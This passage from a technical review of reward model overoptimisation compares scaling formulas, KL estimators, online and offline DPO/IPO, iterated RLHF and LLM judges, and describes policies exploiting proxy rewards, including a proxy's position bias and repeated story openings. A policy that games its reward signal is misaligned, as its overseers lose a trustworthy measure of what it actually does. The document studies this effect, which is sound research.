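Having many data points helps distinguish the formulas, but not reliably. Suppose the reinforcement learning formula is exactly right, and a study has data points spread evenly from half the peak distance to twice the peak distance. The best-fitting quadratic in d then misses the true curve by about 6% of the peak height (root mean square), or 0.9 points for a 15-point rise. With sampling noise of 3.1 points, this misfit would raise the total error only to 3.3 points. The Pythia study has 35 data points for each method and model size, from seven values of λ and five checkpoints. With 35 independent sampling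 errors of 3.1 points, the quadratic would still fit better than the true formula in about one repetition in five. Using the same 256 posts every time makes differences between data points somewhat more precise than this calculation assumes, but differences between training runs add noise that it ignores.

Measuring at larger distances is more efficient than adding prompts. If the points start near d = 0, the misfit grows in proportion to the largest distance in the data, so doubling that distance helps distinguish the curves as much as using four times as many prompts.

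### Turning win rates into rewards

Unlike the reward in the 2022 formulas, a win rate has bounds and doesn't start at zero. Under Bradley–Terry, the win rate w against a fixed opponent is the logistic function of a reward gap, so we can recover the gap by inverting that function. Subtracting the reference policy's own gap, from its win rate w₀ against the same opponent, gives a gain that starts at zero:

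gain = log( w/(1 − w) ) − log( w₀/(1 − w₀) )

For a reference policy that wins 40% of its comparisons, the conversion gives:

| Win rate | Gain in reward | Standard error with 256 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 1.79 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 3.35 | 0.29 |

The standard errors do not include the uncertainty in w₀. The function that converts win rate to gain is nearly straight between about 30% and 70%, so in that range converting mainly helps by giving the curve the correct starting point. Above that range, the conversion also changes the curve's shape, which could change which formula fits best. It cannot move the peak, because a higher win rate always converts to a higher gain.

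The conversion also makes results against different opponents easier to compare, provided the judge is the same and the Bradley–Terry model holds. In the 8B Llama experiments described above, DPO's win rates of 51.8%, 45.0% and 34.7% against the starting model become gains of 0.07, −0.20 and −0.63.

Converting a win rate into an average reward gap with the inverse logistic function is exact only if the gap is the same for every prompt. Suppose one policy has a gap of 1 on all prompts, and another has a gap of 4 on half of them and −1 on the rest. The second has the higher average gap, 1.5 against 1, but the lower win rate, 63% against 73%. If optimisation makes some answers much better and others worse, win rate and average reward can therefore peak at different KL distances from the initial policy, and no formula applied to the overall win rate can correct for this. A study with a gold reward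 model can avoid the problem by also reporting the average gold score.

### Equal KL is not equal optimisation

An example shows why Gao and colleagues advise against comparing algorithms by KL. Suppose a policy learns to open every answer with a phrase that the reference policy uses 1% of the time, and the phrase affects neither the proxy nor the gold reward. If the rest of the answer doesn't depend on the phrase, the habit adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL. This moves a policy from d = 2 to d = 2.9, or from d = 5 to d = 5.4.

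Because the shift is uneven, dividing by the peak distance doesn't remove it. If the wasted KL were a constant share of the total, it would stretch all distances by the same factor, and the same formula would still fit. Which formula fits an algorithm therefore depends partly on how the algorithm wastes KL during training.

Stretching the horizontal axis unevenly can turn either 2022 curve into the other. The reinforcement learning curve at u = 2 has the same relative height as the best-of-n curve at u = 1.62, and every other point has a similar counterpart. We therefore can't tell from the formulas alone whether two algorithms exploit a reward model in the same way.

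Gao and colleagues got more similar curves for best-of-n and PPO by putting proxy reward on the horizontal axis instead of KL divergence. This doesn't work directly for DPO, because its proxy is the implicit reward, whose average over the policy's own responses is λ times the KL divergence. Plotting gold reward against implicit reward would only rescale the KL axis, by a different factor for each λ. A usable alternative would need a separate reward model, trained on the same pairs, to score the DPO policy's responses.

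### Estimating KL from samples

The simplest way to estimate a trained policy's KL is to sample responses from it and average their log ratios. This estimate is correct on average, but it can be negative because individual log ratios can be negative.

A popular alternative, from Schulman, who co-wrote the 2022 study, adds π₀(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1 to each log ratio. The extra term averages to zero over the policy's responses, and the sum is never negative. The weakness is that the ratio becomes enormous when the trained policy produces a response that was common under the reference policy but is now rare.

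Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, proposed a third estimator. It also samples responses from the trained policy. But at each position it computes the exact KL between the two models' distributions over the next token, instead of using only the token that the policy happened to pick. They compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model that they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts:

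| Estimator | One response per prompt | Ten responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average log ratio | 6.76 ± 0.16 nats | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| With Schulman's extra term | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact KL at each token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

On the horizontal axis of an overoptimisation plot, the simple average would put this model at d = 2.60, with an error of about 0.03. With Schulman's term, one standard error either way spans 1.9 to 3.0, which is wide enough to put a policy on the wrong side of a peak. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability. Schulman's term does less harm when the two policies are close together, and Amini and colleagues note that a better-chosen multiple of it avoids the problem but does not improve much on the simple average.

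Whichever estimator a study uses, it must sample the responses from the policy it is measuring. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, Schulman's estimator still gives a non-negative number when applied to text from any other source, but that number doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction. With DPO, it is easy to use the dataset's responses by mistake, because the training code already has their log ratios.

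KL estimates are also poor very close to the reference policy. The variance of the log ratio there is about twice the KL, so at d = 0.1, where the KL is 0.01 nats, 256 samples give a standard error of about 0.009, almost as large as the KL. This makes the region a poor place to compare the two formulas, although they differ there too.

### Points along one run and points from separate runs

The 2022 PPO curves follow single runs, so they show the effect of training for longer. The 2024 curves also compare the final models from separate runs with different values of λ, which shows the effect of choosing a weaker constraint.

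Final models from different runs can show a different trend from checkpoints within a run. If each run improves steadily and then levels off, but runs with a smaller λ level off at a larger distance d and a lower win rate, the final models would show a decline with distance even though no run got worse. Stopping early would not help in that case. The Pythia runs did decline within the pass over the data, so this isn't the whole explanation there, but pooling checkpoints with final models can still distort the fitted curve. One could check this by comparing the win rates of a checkpoint from a run with a small λ and a final model trained with a larger λ at the same d.

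Points from one run also share a random seed and an order of training examples. If the run is unusually good or bad, all its points shift in the same direction, and the curve through them can be smooth but still wrong. The 35 points per curve in the Pythia study come from only seven runs. Rafailov and colleagues say they used their limited budget to cover many settings instead of repeating any.

Best-of-n curves reuse the same responses for every n, so neighbouring points share most of their error. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that its shape is right.

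### In-sample fit and advance prediction

Researchers who fit scaling laws to the loss of pretrained models face the same difficulty. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses it as the Rashomon effect, the statistical term for several models fitting the same data about equally well. Such fits matter because people use them to predict results at untried scales. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that three extra coefficients will naturally improve a formula's fit to its own data. Cross-validation on random points is only a slightly harder test, since each held-out point usually lies between points used in the fit. The most informative test is to predict points outside the range of the fit.

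Two overoptimisation curves can fit the same data almost equally well and still give very different predictions outside its range. The curves d(1 − 0.5 log d) and d(1.3466 − 0.3466d) agree at d = 1 and d = 2, and differ by only 0.04 at d = 1.5. At d = 4, however, the first gives 1.23 and the second −0.16. A single measurement there could distinguish the two formulas even if goodness of fit between d = 1 and d = 2 could not.

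*Predict before you train* (2026) reports such a test in particle physics. After fitting a formula to small models, the researchers trained five more, using up to 113 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. All five losses were within 1% of the prediction. The 2022 extension of the best-of-n curve was a similar test over a much shorter range, but neither the 2022 nor the 2024 study tested the reinforcement learning formula this way.

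Predictions also need error bars. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends held-out scales and repeated seeds, and shows that the uncertainty of a power-law forecast widens with the logarithm of the distance from the data. The same is true of the reinforcement learning formula, in which R/d is linear in log d, so an error in the fitted slope produces a larger error in R/d the further the forecast extends beyond the data.

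### An experiment that could test all four kinds of transfer

No published study mentioned so far could settle whether the law transfers in each of the four senses. Aouad and colleagues come closest in design, but they trained no policies and compared formulas for the amount of data instead of the distance.

A better test would use one gold reward model to label one set of comparisons and to score every result. Every algorithm would start from the same reference policy. Best-of-n and PPO would use a proxy reward model trained on the comparisons, while DPO and IPO would train on them directly. Each configuration would need several seeds, and KL would be estimated from fresh samples with the same low-variance estimator for all the trained policies.

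Researchers would fit each formula up to a distance fixed in advance, publish the predictions, and only then collect data at greater distances, ideally up to at least twice the peak distance. PPO would reach those distances with longer training, and DPO with a smaller λ or more passes over the data. Best-of-n would need much more compute. If its peak were at d = 1.5, reaching d = 3 would require a KL of 9 nats, or about 22,000 samples per prompt.

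| Kind of transfer | What to compare | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Same rise and fall | Gold reward at the peak and at the largest distance | A fall larger than the variation between seeds, under every algorithm |
| Same formula | Prediction errors at the held-out distances | The same two-coefficient formula predicts best for every algorithm |
| Same coefficients or peak | α, β and the peak distance, with error bars | Intervals that overlap and are narrow enough to be informative |
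| Same change with scale | α and β at several model sizes, with the largest held out | Trends from one algorithm predict the coefficients of another |

It would also help to fit the power law d(α − βd^γ), which links the reinforcement learning curve (γ near 0) to the best-of-n curve (γ = 1). In rescaled form it is u(1 + γ − u^γ)/γ. At u = 2 and γ = 0.5 this gives 0.34, roughly midway between the best-of-n value of 0 and the reinforcement learning value of 0.61. An interval for γ would show how well the data distinguish the two formulas, which can't be learned from just picking the better fit.

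DPO uses one network as both policy and reward model, so a fair comparison of how DPO and PPO scale would need an experiment that enlarges PPO's policy and proxy reward model together, as well as the usual one that varies only the proxy's size.

Some algorithms may never move the policy far enough from the reference policy to test the formula. In the 2024 experiments, the 6.9B model trained with IPO declined little or not at all, and both formulas can fit the rise in such data equally well. Such an algorithm would best be recorded as "untested", even if the 2022 curve passes through every point.

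## Online and offline training under a common gold standard

PPO and DPO differ in their loss, the source of their responses and whether they use a separate reward model, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one of these. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same IPO loss for online and offline training, so its comparison depends mainly on where the training pairs come from.

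### One loss, two sources of responses

For each of four public datasets, the researchers, all at Google DeepMind, trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters. A preference model reads two responses to a prompt and estimates the probability that the first is better. The datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The gold model relabelled every pair, and the researchers used the new labels in two ways:

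- Offline training applied the IPO loss directly to the relabelled pairs.
- Online training first fitted a proxy preference model to the relabelled pairs. The policy then repeatedly generated two responses per prompt, the proxy picked the winner, and the IPO loss updated the policy.

The policies and proxies each had 770 million parameters, and all policies started from the same fine-tuned model. Both methods received the same information from the gold model. The researchers measured gold reward by having the gold model compare each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, a policy trained online on the gold model's verdicts. They estimated KL from fresh responses by computing the exact KL at each token, the low-variance method described in the previous section.

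Under both methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Online training usually had the higher win rate at a given KL, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Offline training had a tuning advantage, because the researchers pooled its results from three learning rates, three values of λ and two training lengths, but used only one setting for online training.

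The gap at equal KL could partly reflect wasted KL, but the difference in peak height could not, because wasted KL only moves the peak along the horizontal axis. Tang and colleagues did not fit the 2022 formulas, in which α and β alone determine the peak's height. The rise and fall carried over from online to offline training in this experiment, but if one of those formulas describes both methods, at least one coefficient must differ between them.

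The proxy preference models also slightly favoured a response because of its position in the pair, and online training easily exploited this bias. The researchers therefore had the preference model judge each pair in both orders and compared the two results.

### Possible causes of the gap

Online training uses many more responses than the fixed dataset contains, so better coverage might explain its advantage. To test this, the researchers saved every pair generated in an online run, with the proxy's labels, and used them for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, the offline policy trained on the same prompts, responses and labels but lost most of the online run's advantage. On Chatbot Arena, however, training on shuffled pairs came close to online performance.

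The shuffled pairs also test whether the separate preference model explains the gap. The offline policy trained on the online policy's responses, with that model's labels, and still did worse. For IPO, performance depended on when the policy saw each pair. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, so they only have to come from a policy similar to the current one.

Low-quality training responses were another possible cause. To test this, Tang and colleagues generated both responses in each pair with a finished online policy, which had a high win rate, and labelled them with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. Pairs that included at least one response from the starting model worked better, even though that model's responses were worse. The researchers suggest that such pairs resemble the first stage of online training, when the policy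 is still close to its starting point.

Proxies were also better than policies at picking the winner of a pair. They reached 70–90% accuracy on their training pairs, while offline policies, judged by their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70%. Higher accuracy did not make a policy write better responses. Online policies wrote the best responses but scored below 50% on the fixed pairs, and accuracy had little correlation with win rate among offline policies. The proxy became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the data, which partly explains why online training overoptimised too.

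The researchers next replaced IPO with a loss that raises the probability of the winning response and ignores the losing one. Online training kept its advantage, again except on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, though, offline training on the shuffled pairs did about as well as online training, so the advantage probably came mainly from coverage. How much the order of the pairs matters therefore depends on the loss.

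The gap shrank only slowly as policies grew. Tang and colleagues tried 3B and 11B policies with the same proxy. The 3B policies reached a higher peak than the 770M ones at a similar KL, much as in the 2022 comparison of 1.2B and 6B policies. The researchers caution that KL values are not strictly comparable across policy sizes, since each size has its own starting model. They also acknowledge that their T5 models were not state of the art in 2024, which may affect the conclusions.

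### PPO against DPO in 2024

Two other studies from 2024 compared DPO with PPO directly. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) report that PPO outperformed DPO in all their experiments, which ranged from dialogue to competitive programming. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where the best response was known, PPO learned the best policy, while DPO gave extra probability to some responses missing from the preference data.

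Their PPO needed careful tuning, including large batches and a reference model that they updated as a moving average of the policy. The KL penalty therefore keeps the policy close to its own recent versions instead of to the starting model. This makes the result hard to place on a 2022-style curve, which measures distance from a fixed reference policy.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a smaller advantage for PPO. They trained 13B models with both methods on the same preference data and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

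| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO was ahead by 0.7 points on average, much less than the 6-point gap between the best and worst datasets. It did better on coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (2.5), so the overall lead depends partly on the choice of benchmarks.

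Ivison and colleagues also tested a larger reward model, which is associated with a higher peak under the 2022 laws. Replacing a 13B reward model with a 70B one trained on the same UltraFeedback data raised best-of-n's gain over the starting model from 5.8 to 10.3 points. The average score after PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, although accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%. The best-of-n and PPO averages appear to cover different tests, since the starting model scores about 51 in one and 56.8 in the other. Even so, the larger reward model seems to have helped best-of-n much more than PPO.

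These benchmark scores come from finished models and do not track gold reward as optimisation proceeds. If DPO scores lower, its peak gold reward may be lower, or training may have stopped too early or too late. PPO's lead is consistent with the advantage of online training that Tang and colleagues found, but it does not show how either method overoptimises.

### What the 2022 formula predicts for repeated rounds

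Another way to keep the training data fresh is to repeat the whole process. After each round, people label responses from the latest policy, a new reward model trains on the labels, and PPO continues. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit.

Suppose k rounds cover a total distance d, with each round covering d/k. If every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, it adds

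(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

to the gold reward. There are k such rounds, so the total is

d(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

A single run over the same distance gives d(α − β log d). Using k rounds therefore adds βd log k.

For α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, a single run ends with a gold reward of 4 × (1 − 0.5 log 4) = 1.23. This is below the run's maximum of 1.36, so it has overoptimised. If the same distance is split into four rounds, each covers a distance of 1. Since log 1 = 0, each round adds α, for a total of 4.0.

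The calculation rests on two assumptions:

1. α and β stay the same in every round. The fourth reward model must be as good a guide to the third policy's responses as the first was to the starting model's, and the policy must have as much left to gain.
2. Distances add up, so four rounds of length 1 take the policy to d = 4. Gao and colleagues base this on their PPO runs, in which KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

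The second assumption holds if every round moves the policy in the same direction. If the rounds moved it in unrelated directions, the KL values would add instead, at least for small changes. Four rounds of 1 nat would give 4 nats, or d = 2. The gold reward would still be 4.0, but at half the distance, so a plot against total distance would make repeated rounds look even better than the formula predicts.

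Under the formula, each doubling of the number of rounds adds βd log 2, without limit. This can't be true for very short rounds, and Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some maximum k. The gain is unlimited because the formula's slope is infinite at d = 0, and adding rounds keeps more of the run near that point. The table compares this formula with d(α − β log(1 + d)), which has a finite slope at d = 0 but which they rejected because it extrapolated less well. Both rows use α = 1, β = 0.5 and a total distance of 4.

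| Number of rounds | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward under d(α − β log d) | 1.23 | 2.61 | 4.00 | 5.39 |
| Gold reward under d(α − β log(1 + d)) | 0.78 | 1.80 | 2.61 | 3.19 |

Under the alternative formula, the total cannot exceed αd, which is 4 here. Both formulas predict that a few rounds help a lot, but their predictions differ on whether many short rounds continue to help. The answer depends on the part of the curve where the 2022 formula is least reliable.

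### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a fixed gold reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new proxy was trained on the labels. PPO then ran for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Most configurations used eight random seeds.

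With the best procedure, gold reward rose each round and the gap between proxy and gold reward shrank. The gains got smaller each time and largely levelled off after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained in the fourth.

However, that procedure differs from the one in the formula. Wolf and colleagues reset the policy to the original fine-tuned model at the start of every round, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds. Later rounds did better only because the proxy had improved, which in the formula means that α or β had changed.

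The proxy improved partly because it had more data. In the best procedure, it trained on the labels from all rounds so far, which grew from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000. In the 2022 experiments, reward models also began to learn much more once they had around 2,000 comparisons. Fresh responses also helped. When the proxy trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, the fourth round still did much better than the first. Gold reward in the first round fell sharply beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative, but in the fourth it stayed positive. Training on only the latest comparisons was somewhat worse than training on all the labels, and the runs that used only the latest proxy had just four seeds.

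Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes. The policy overoptimised in both the first and second rounds, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. The researchers attribute this to falling entropy: the policy's responses became less varied, which left PPO with fewer alternatives. Starting from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final policy weights worked better, but the runs that had overoptimised most still did not recover.

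This failure is consistent with the formula, which implies that long rounds lower the gold reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, this happens in any round longer than d = 7.4, and 200 nats corresponds to d = 14. The benefit of repetition depends on stopping each round early, but Wolf and colleagues used the same number of steps in every round and did not fit the formula to their results. A direct test would fix the total distance, start each round from the latest policy, and check whether gold reward rises by βd log 2 each time the number of rounds doubles.

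The experiments cast doubt on the assumption that the coefficients are constant. If falling entropy leaves less to gain in later rounds, α should shrink. The levelling-off after three rounds also suggests that each new proxy brings less improvement than the last, although those runs restarted from the original model.

Combining the proxies from successive rounds did not replace collecting more data. With 70M-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or weights of all the proxies so far worked no better than using the latest one. With 160M-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score had, by the fourth round, come close to matching training on all the labels.

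### Online DPO with judges that write their verdicts

The most recent of these studies applies the DPO loss to responses generated during training. Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write short stories. For each prompt, the current policy wrote two stories, a proxy judge chose the better one, and DPO updated the policy on that pair. The judges were language models that gave their verdicts as text, not as scores.

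The gold judge was a 32B model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, in which the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then used it to label other pairs of human-written stories, and trained two kinds of proxy judge on them, with 0.6B to 14B parameters. Answer-only judges learned to give the verdict directly by imitating labelled examples. Reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct verdict.

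The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs, but the answer-only judges led to higher peaks in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows their lead at the peak in Elo points, computed from the gold judge's verdicts on pairs of stories. A lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning a comparison.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
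| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to about a 67% chance of winning a comparison. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. All eight cover only uncertainty from the recorded comparisons, so retraining with new seeds could change the results by more.

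Accuracy was also a poor guide to choosing between successive versions of one 4B reasoning judge. Its accuracy on fixed pairs rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained a better policy. Earlier work found that accuracy only partly predicts how a scalar reward model will behave in optimisation, and this result extends that finding to judges that write text.

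Some runs clearly overoptimised. When a 4B reasoning judge trained a 4B policy, its own rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Over all eight settings, gold ratings fell from their peak to the end of training by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with answer-only judges. Online DPO can therefore show the same rise and fall as the older methods. There was no offline run, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the gap Tang and colleagues measured persists in newer models.

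Under reasoning judges, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4B policy at about step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of training. This looks different from the 2022 result, in which policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL. The difference may arise only because one result is measured in steps and the other in KL, since a larger policy might cover the same KL distance in fewer steps. Checking this would require reliable KL measurements.

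Larger judges generally led to higher peaks, especially when they gave only a verdict. Raychev and colleagues fitted the average of each run's five best gold ratings as a linear function of the logarithms of policy and judge size. For these answer-only judges, doubling the judge's size added about 136 points and doubling the policy's size added about 176. The fit has an R² of 95%, but it uses six coefficients for 16 settings, and the researchers treat it as a description of those runs, not a scaling law. It describes the height of the peak and gives no α or β values to compare with the 2022 trends.

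### The effect of λ and the missing KL law

In a separate experiment with an answer-only judge, Raychev and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 down to 0.002. Lower values generally gave higher gold ratings, though λ = 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. Among the checkpoints with a saved KL value, the highest rating was 357 at λ = 0.1 and 1,122 at λ = 0.002. The λ = 0.1 run reached about 378 at its last checkpoint, which has no saved KL value. In the offline Pythia runs, however, policies with a small λ often peaked early and then declined.

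These results need not conflict if all runs follow roughly one curve of gold reward against distance, as the penalised and unpenalised PPO runs did in 2022. A lower λ would then help while the policies are still on the rising part of the curve. This experiment ended after 260 steps, against about 460 in the main runs, so the weakly constrained policies may not have reached a peak. The experiment supports a small λ for short runs of this kind, but not for longer ones.

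Plotting the ratings against d would settle the question, but Raychev and colleagues had only processed KL values left over from earlier analysis. For the λ experiment, the analysis code had smoothed the values before saving them, and for other runs the researchers could not fully reconstruct the processing. Some saved values were negative, although they used Schulman's estimator, which can't produce negative values. They also could not independently confirm which KL value belonged to which checkpoint. They therefore offer no KL curve as evidence for a scaling law, though the project's archive keeps the curves they fitted in exploratory work. As a result, the study can't show whether either 2022 formula applies to online DPO.

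The gold ratings depend heavily on the judge. As a check, Raychev and colleagues asked a different model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare stories by the two kinds of policy at their gold-rated peaks. They compared 4B policies on 40 prompts in each of two settings, one with policies trained with 4B judges and the other with 14B judges. The policies trained with answer-only judges won 17 comparisons in the first setting and 25 in the second, or 42 of 80 in total. The 95% interval for their win rate is 42% to 63%. The researchers call the check inconclusive.

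This result is inconclusive about which policies write better, but it suggests that the difference is smaller under the second judge than under the gold judge. The leads of 135 and 269 points in these two settings imply about 60 wins in 80 comparisons, and even the lower ends of both intervals imply about 50 wins.

One possible reason is that the gold judge shares preferences with the answer-only proxies. All of them come from the same model family and give verdicts without reasoning. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of their original models on stories unlike those in their training data, but they have not tested this. With the 4B policy and 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the gold-rated peak began with the same line, so a human reader might have put the peak much earlier.

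## Mathematical accounts of the rise and the fall

The 2022 formulas came from curve fitting, but a limit on the rise has been proved. If very high rewards are rare enough under the reference policy, no algorithm can raise average reward faster than in proportion to d. The fall has several competing explanations, which rest on different assumptions and give different predictions for distances that nobody has measured.

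### Why reward grows with the square root of KL

The 2026 formula √min(log M, K) has one limit set by the amount of data and another set by the KL budget K. Aouad and colleagues prove the second with the entropy inequality, which holds for any function f of a response:

average of f under π ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + log( average of e^f under π₀ )

The proof starts by multiplying e^f by π₀/π, which turns the average on the right into an average under π. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so the last term is at least the average of f − log(π/π₀) under π. That is the average of f under π minus the KL, and moving the KL to the other side gives the inequality.

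Now suppose that rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Let f be t times the reward's distance above its average, for some positive t. The average of e^f under π₀ is then e^(t²s²/2), and dividing the inequality by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + ts²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it becomes

gain ≤ s√(2K) = √2 · s · d

When rewards under the initial policy are normally distributed with standard deviation s, raising the average reward by two standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 2 nats, and raising it by four requires at least 8. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient λ achieves the largest gain possible for its KL divergence. It reweights the initial distribution by exp(reward/λ), which raises the average reward by s²/λ at a KL divergence of s²/(2λ²), so the gain equals the upper limit of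 s√(2KL).

Best-of-n comes close to the same ceiling. The expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as s√(2 log n), and log n is about the KL plus one. For s = 1:

| n | KL (nats) | Expected best draw | Ceiling √(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

With normally distributed rewards, an ideal reinforcement learner could therefore beat best-of-n by only 5–9% at these distances. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites a related result for bounded rewards: under some further conditions, the best-of-n policy approaches the optimal KL-constrained policy as n grows. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n in the 2022 experiments. If the proxy rewards were roughly normal, much of that KL was unnecessary, and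 the reinforcement learning formula describes how PPO optimises more than anything inherent in reinforcement learning.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the ceiling holds even if rewards aren't normally distributed, as long as the average of e^(t × (reward − average)) is at most e^(t²s²/2) for every t. Such distributions are called sub-Gaussian. Every bounded reward is sub-Gaussian, but reward models have no built-in bound, because their last layer can output any number. For somewhat heavier tails, which Mroueh calls sub-gamma, the ceiling becomes s√(2K) + cK for some constant c, so reward could grow faster than d. No algorithm can exceed the ceiling, which rises only if the reference policy produces high-reward responses more often.

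The measured proxy rewards under best-of-n curved slightly downwards when plotted against d. Normally distributed rewards would curve slightly upwards, since the gain per unit of d in the table rises from 1.30 to 1.34. One possible reason for the difference is that very good scores are rarer than a normal distribution implies, which would fit the longer tails of bad answers that Aouad and colleagues found in their gold rewards. Another is that the formula for the best-of-n KL overestimates it, which would place the points too far to the right.

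### When the formula overstates the KL of best-of-n

Mroueh proves that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is exact if no two responses have the same reward and rewards vary continuously. A real model has finitely many responses, so it doesn't meet these conditions exactly. The earlier test for a small error requires the probability of the most likely response. Beirami and colleagues also show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws from the reference policy are identical, which is easier to estimate.

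They also show when the formula must fail. If the highest-reward response has probability ε, the true KL levels off at log(1/ε), as in the earlier example with two outputs. With ε = 1%, the limit is 4.6 nats, so at n = 60,000 the formula would give d = 3.2 for best-of-n, while the true value is 2.1.

Beirami and colleagues propose a correction that uses the reference policy's probability for the response that best-of-n keeps. The corrected value never exceeds the one from the usual formula, and is 4.6 nats in this example. They conjecture that it is still an upper bound on average. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests, but they have not proved it.

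### Noise alone cannot produce the fall

The √KL ceiling applies to gold reward as well as to proxy reward, but it doesn't explain why gold reward would fall. For policies that are optimal under a KL penalty, an exact condition does. Each such policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(proxy reward/λ). Differentiating the average gold reward with respect to 1/λ gives

rate of change of gold reward = covariance of gold and proxy reward under the current policy

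Weakening the penalty raises gold reward as long as the current policy's higher-scoring responses tend to be better than its lower-scoring ones, and reduces it once they tend to be worse.

Gao and colleagues discuss possible causes using a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, who divide Goodhart effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones. Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Among responses with a given proxy reward, the average gold reward is then

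average gold + (proxy reward − average proxy) × gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance)

With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, gold reward accounts for 1/1.5 of the proxy's variance, so it rises two thirds as fast as proxy reward. Best-of-1,000 would raise proxy reward by 3.97, of which 2.65 is gold reward and 1.32 is noise. Selecting directly on gold reward would raise gold reward by 3.24.

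The fraction is always positive, so gold reward never falls, as in the calculation by Wen and colleagues. Gao and colleagues' own curves do fall, from which they conclude that either the noise breaks these assumptions or another Goodhart effect is involved.

Independent noise with a different distribution can make average gold reward fall, but not below the reference policy's level. Best-of-n and the KL-penalised optimum both favour responses with higher proxy rewards. If the error is independent of quality, a better response is more likely to have a high proxy reward, so it gets more weight on average than a worse one. If a policy ends up with a lower average gold reward than the reference policy, the proxy's errors must therefore depend on quality.

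### Extremal Goodhart and the meaning of α and β

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation takes the policy beyond the kinds of responses the reward model was trained on. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher and keeps doing so even when extra length no longer helps. They also cite a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which a proxy that ignores some relevant features can cause unlimited loss under any optimisation method.

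Length can also lead to causal Goodhart. Informative answers may be longer and better, so length predicts quality without causing it. Selecting longer answers then increases length but not quality. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in their curves.

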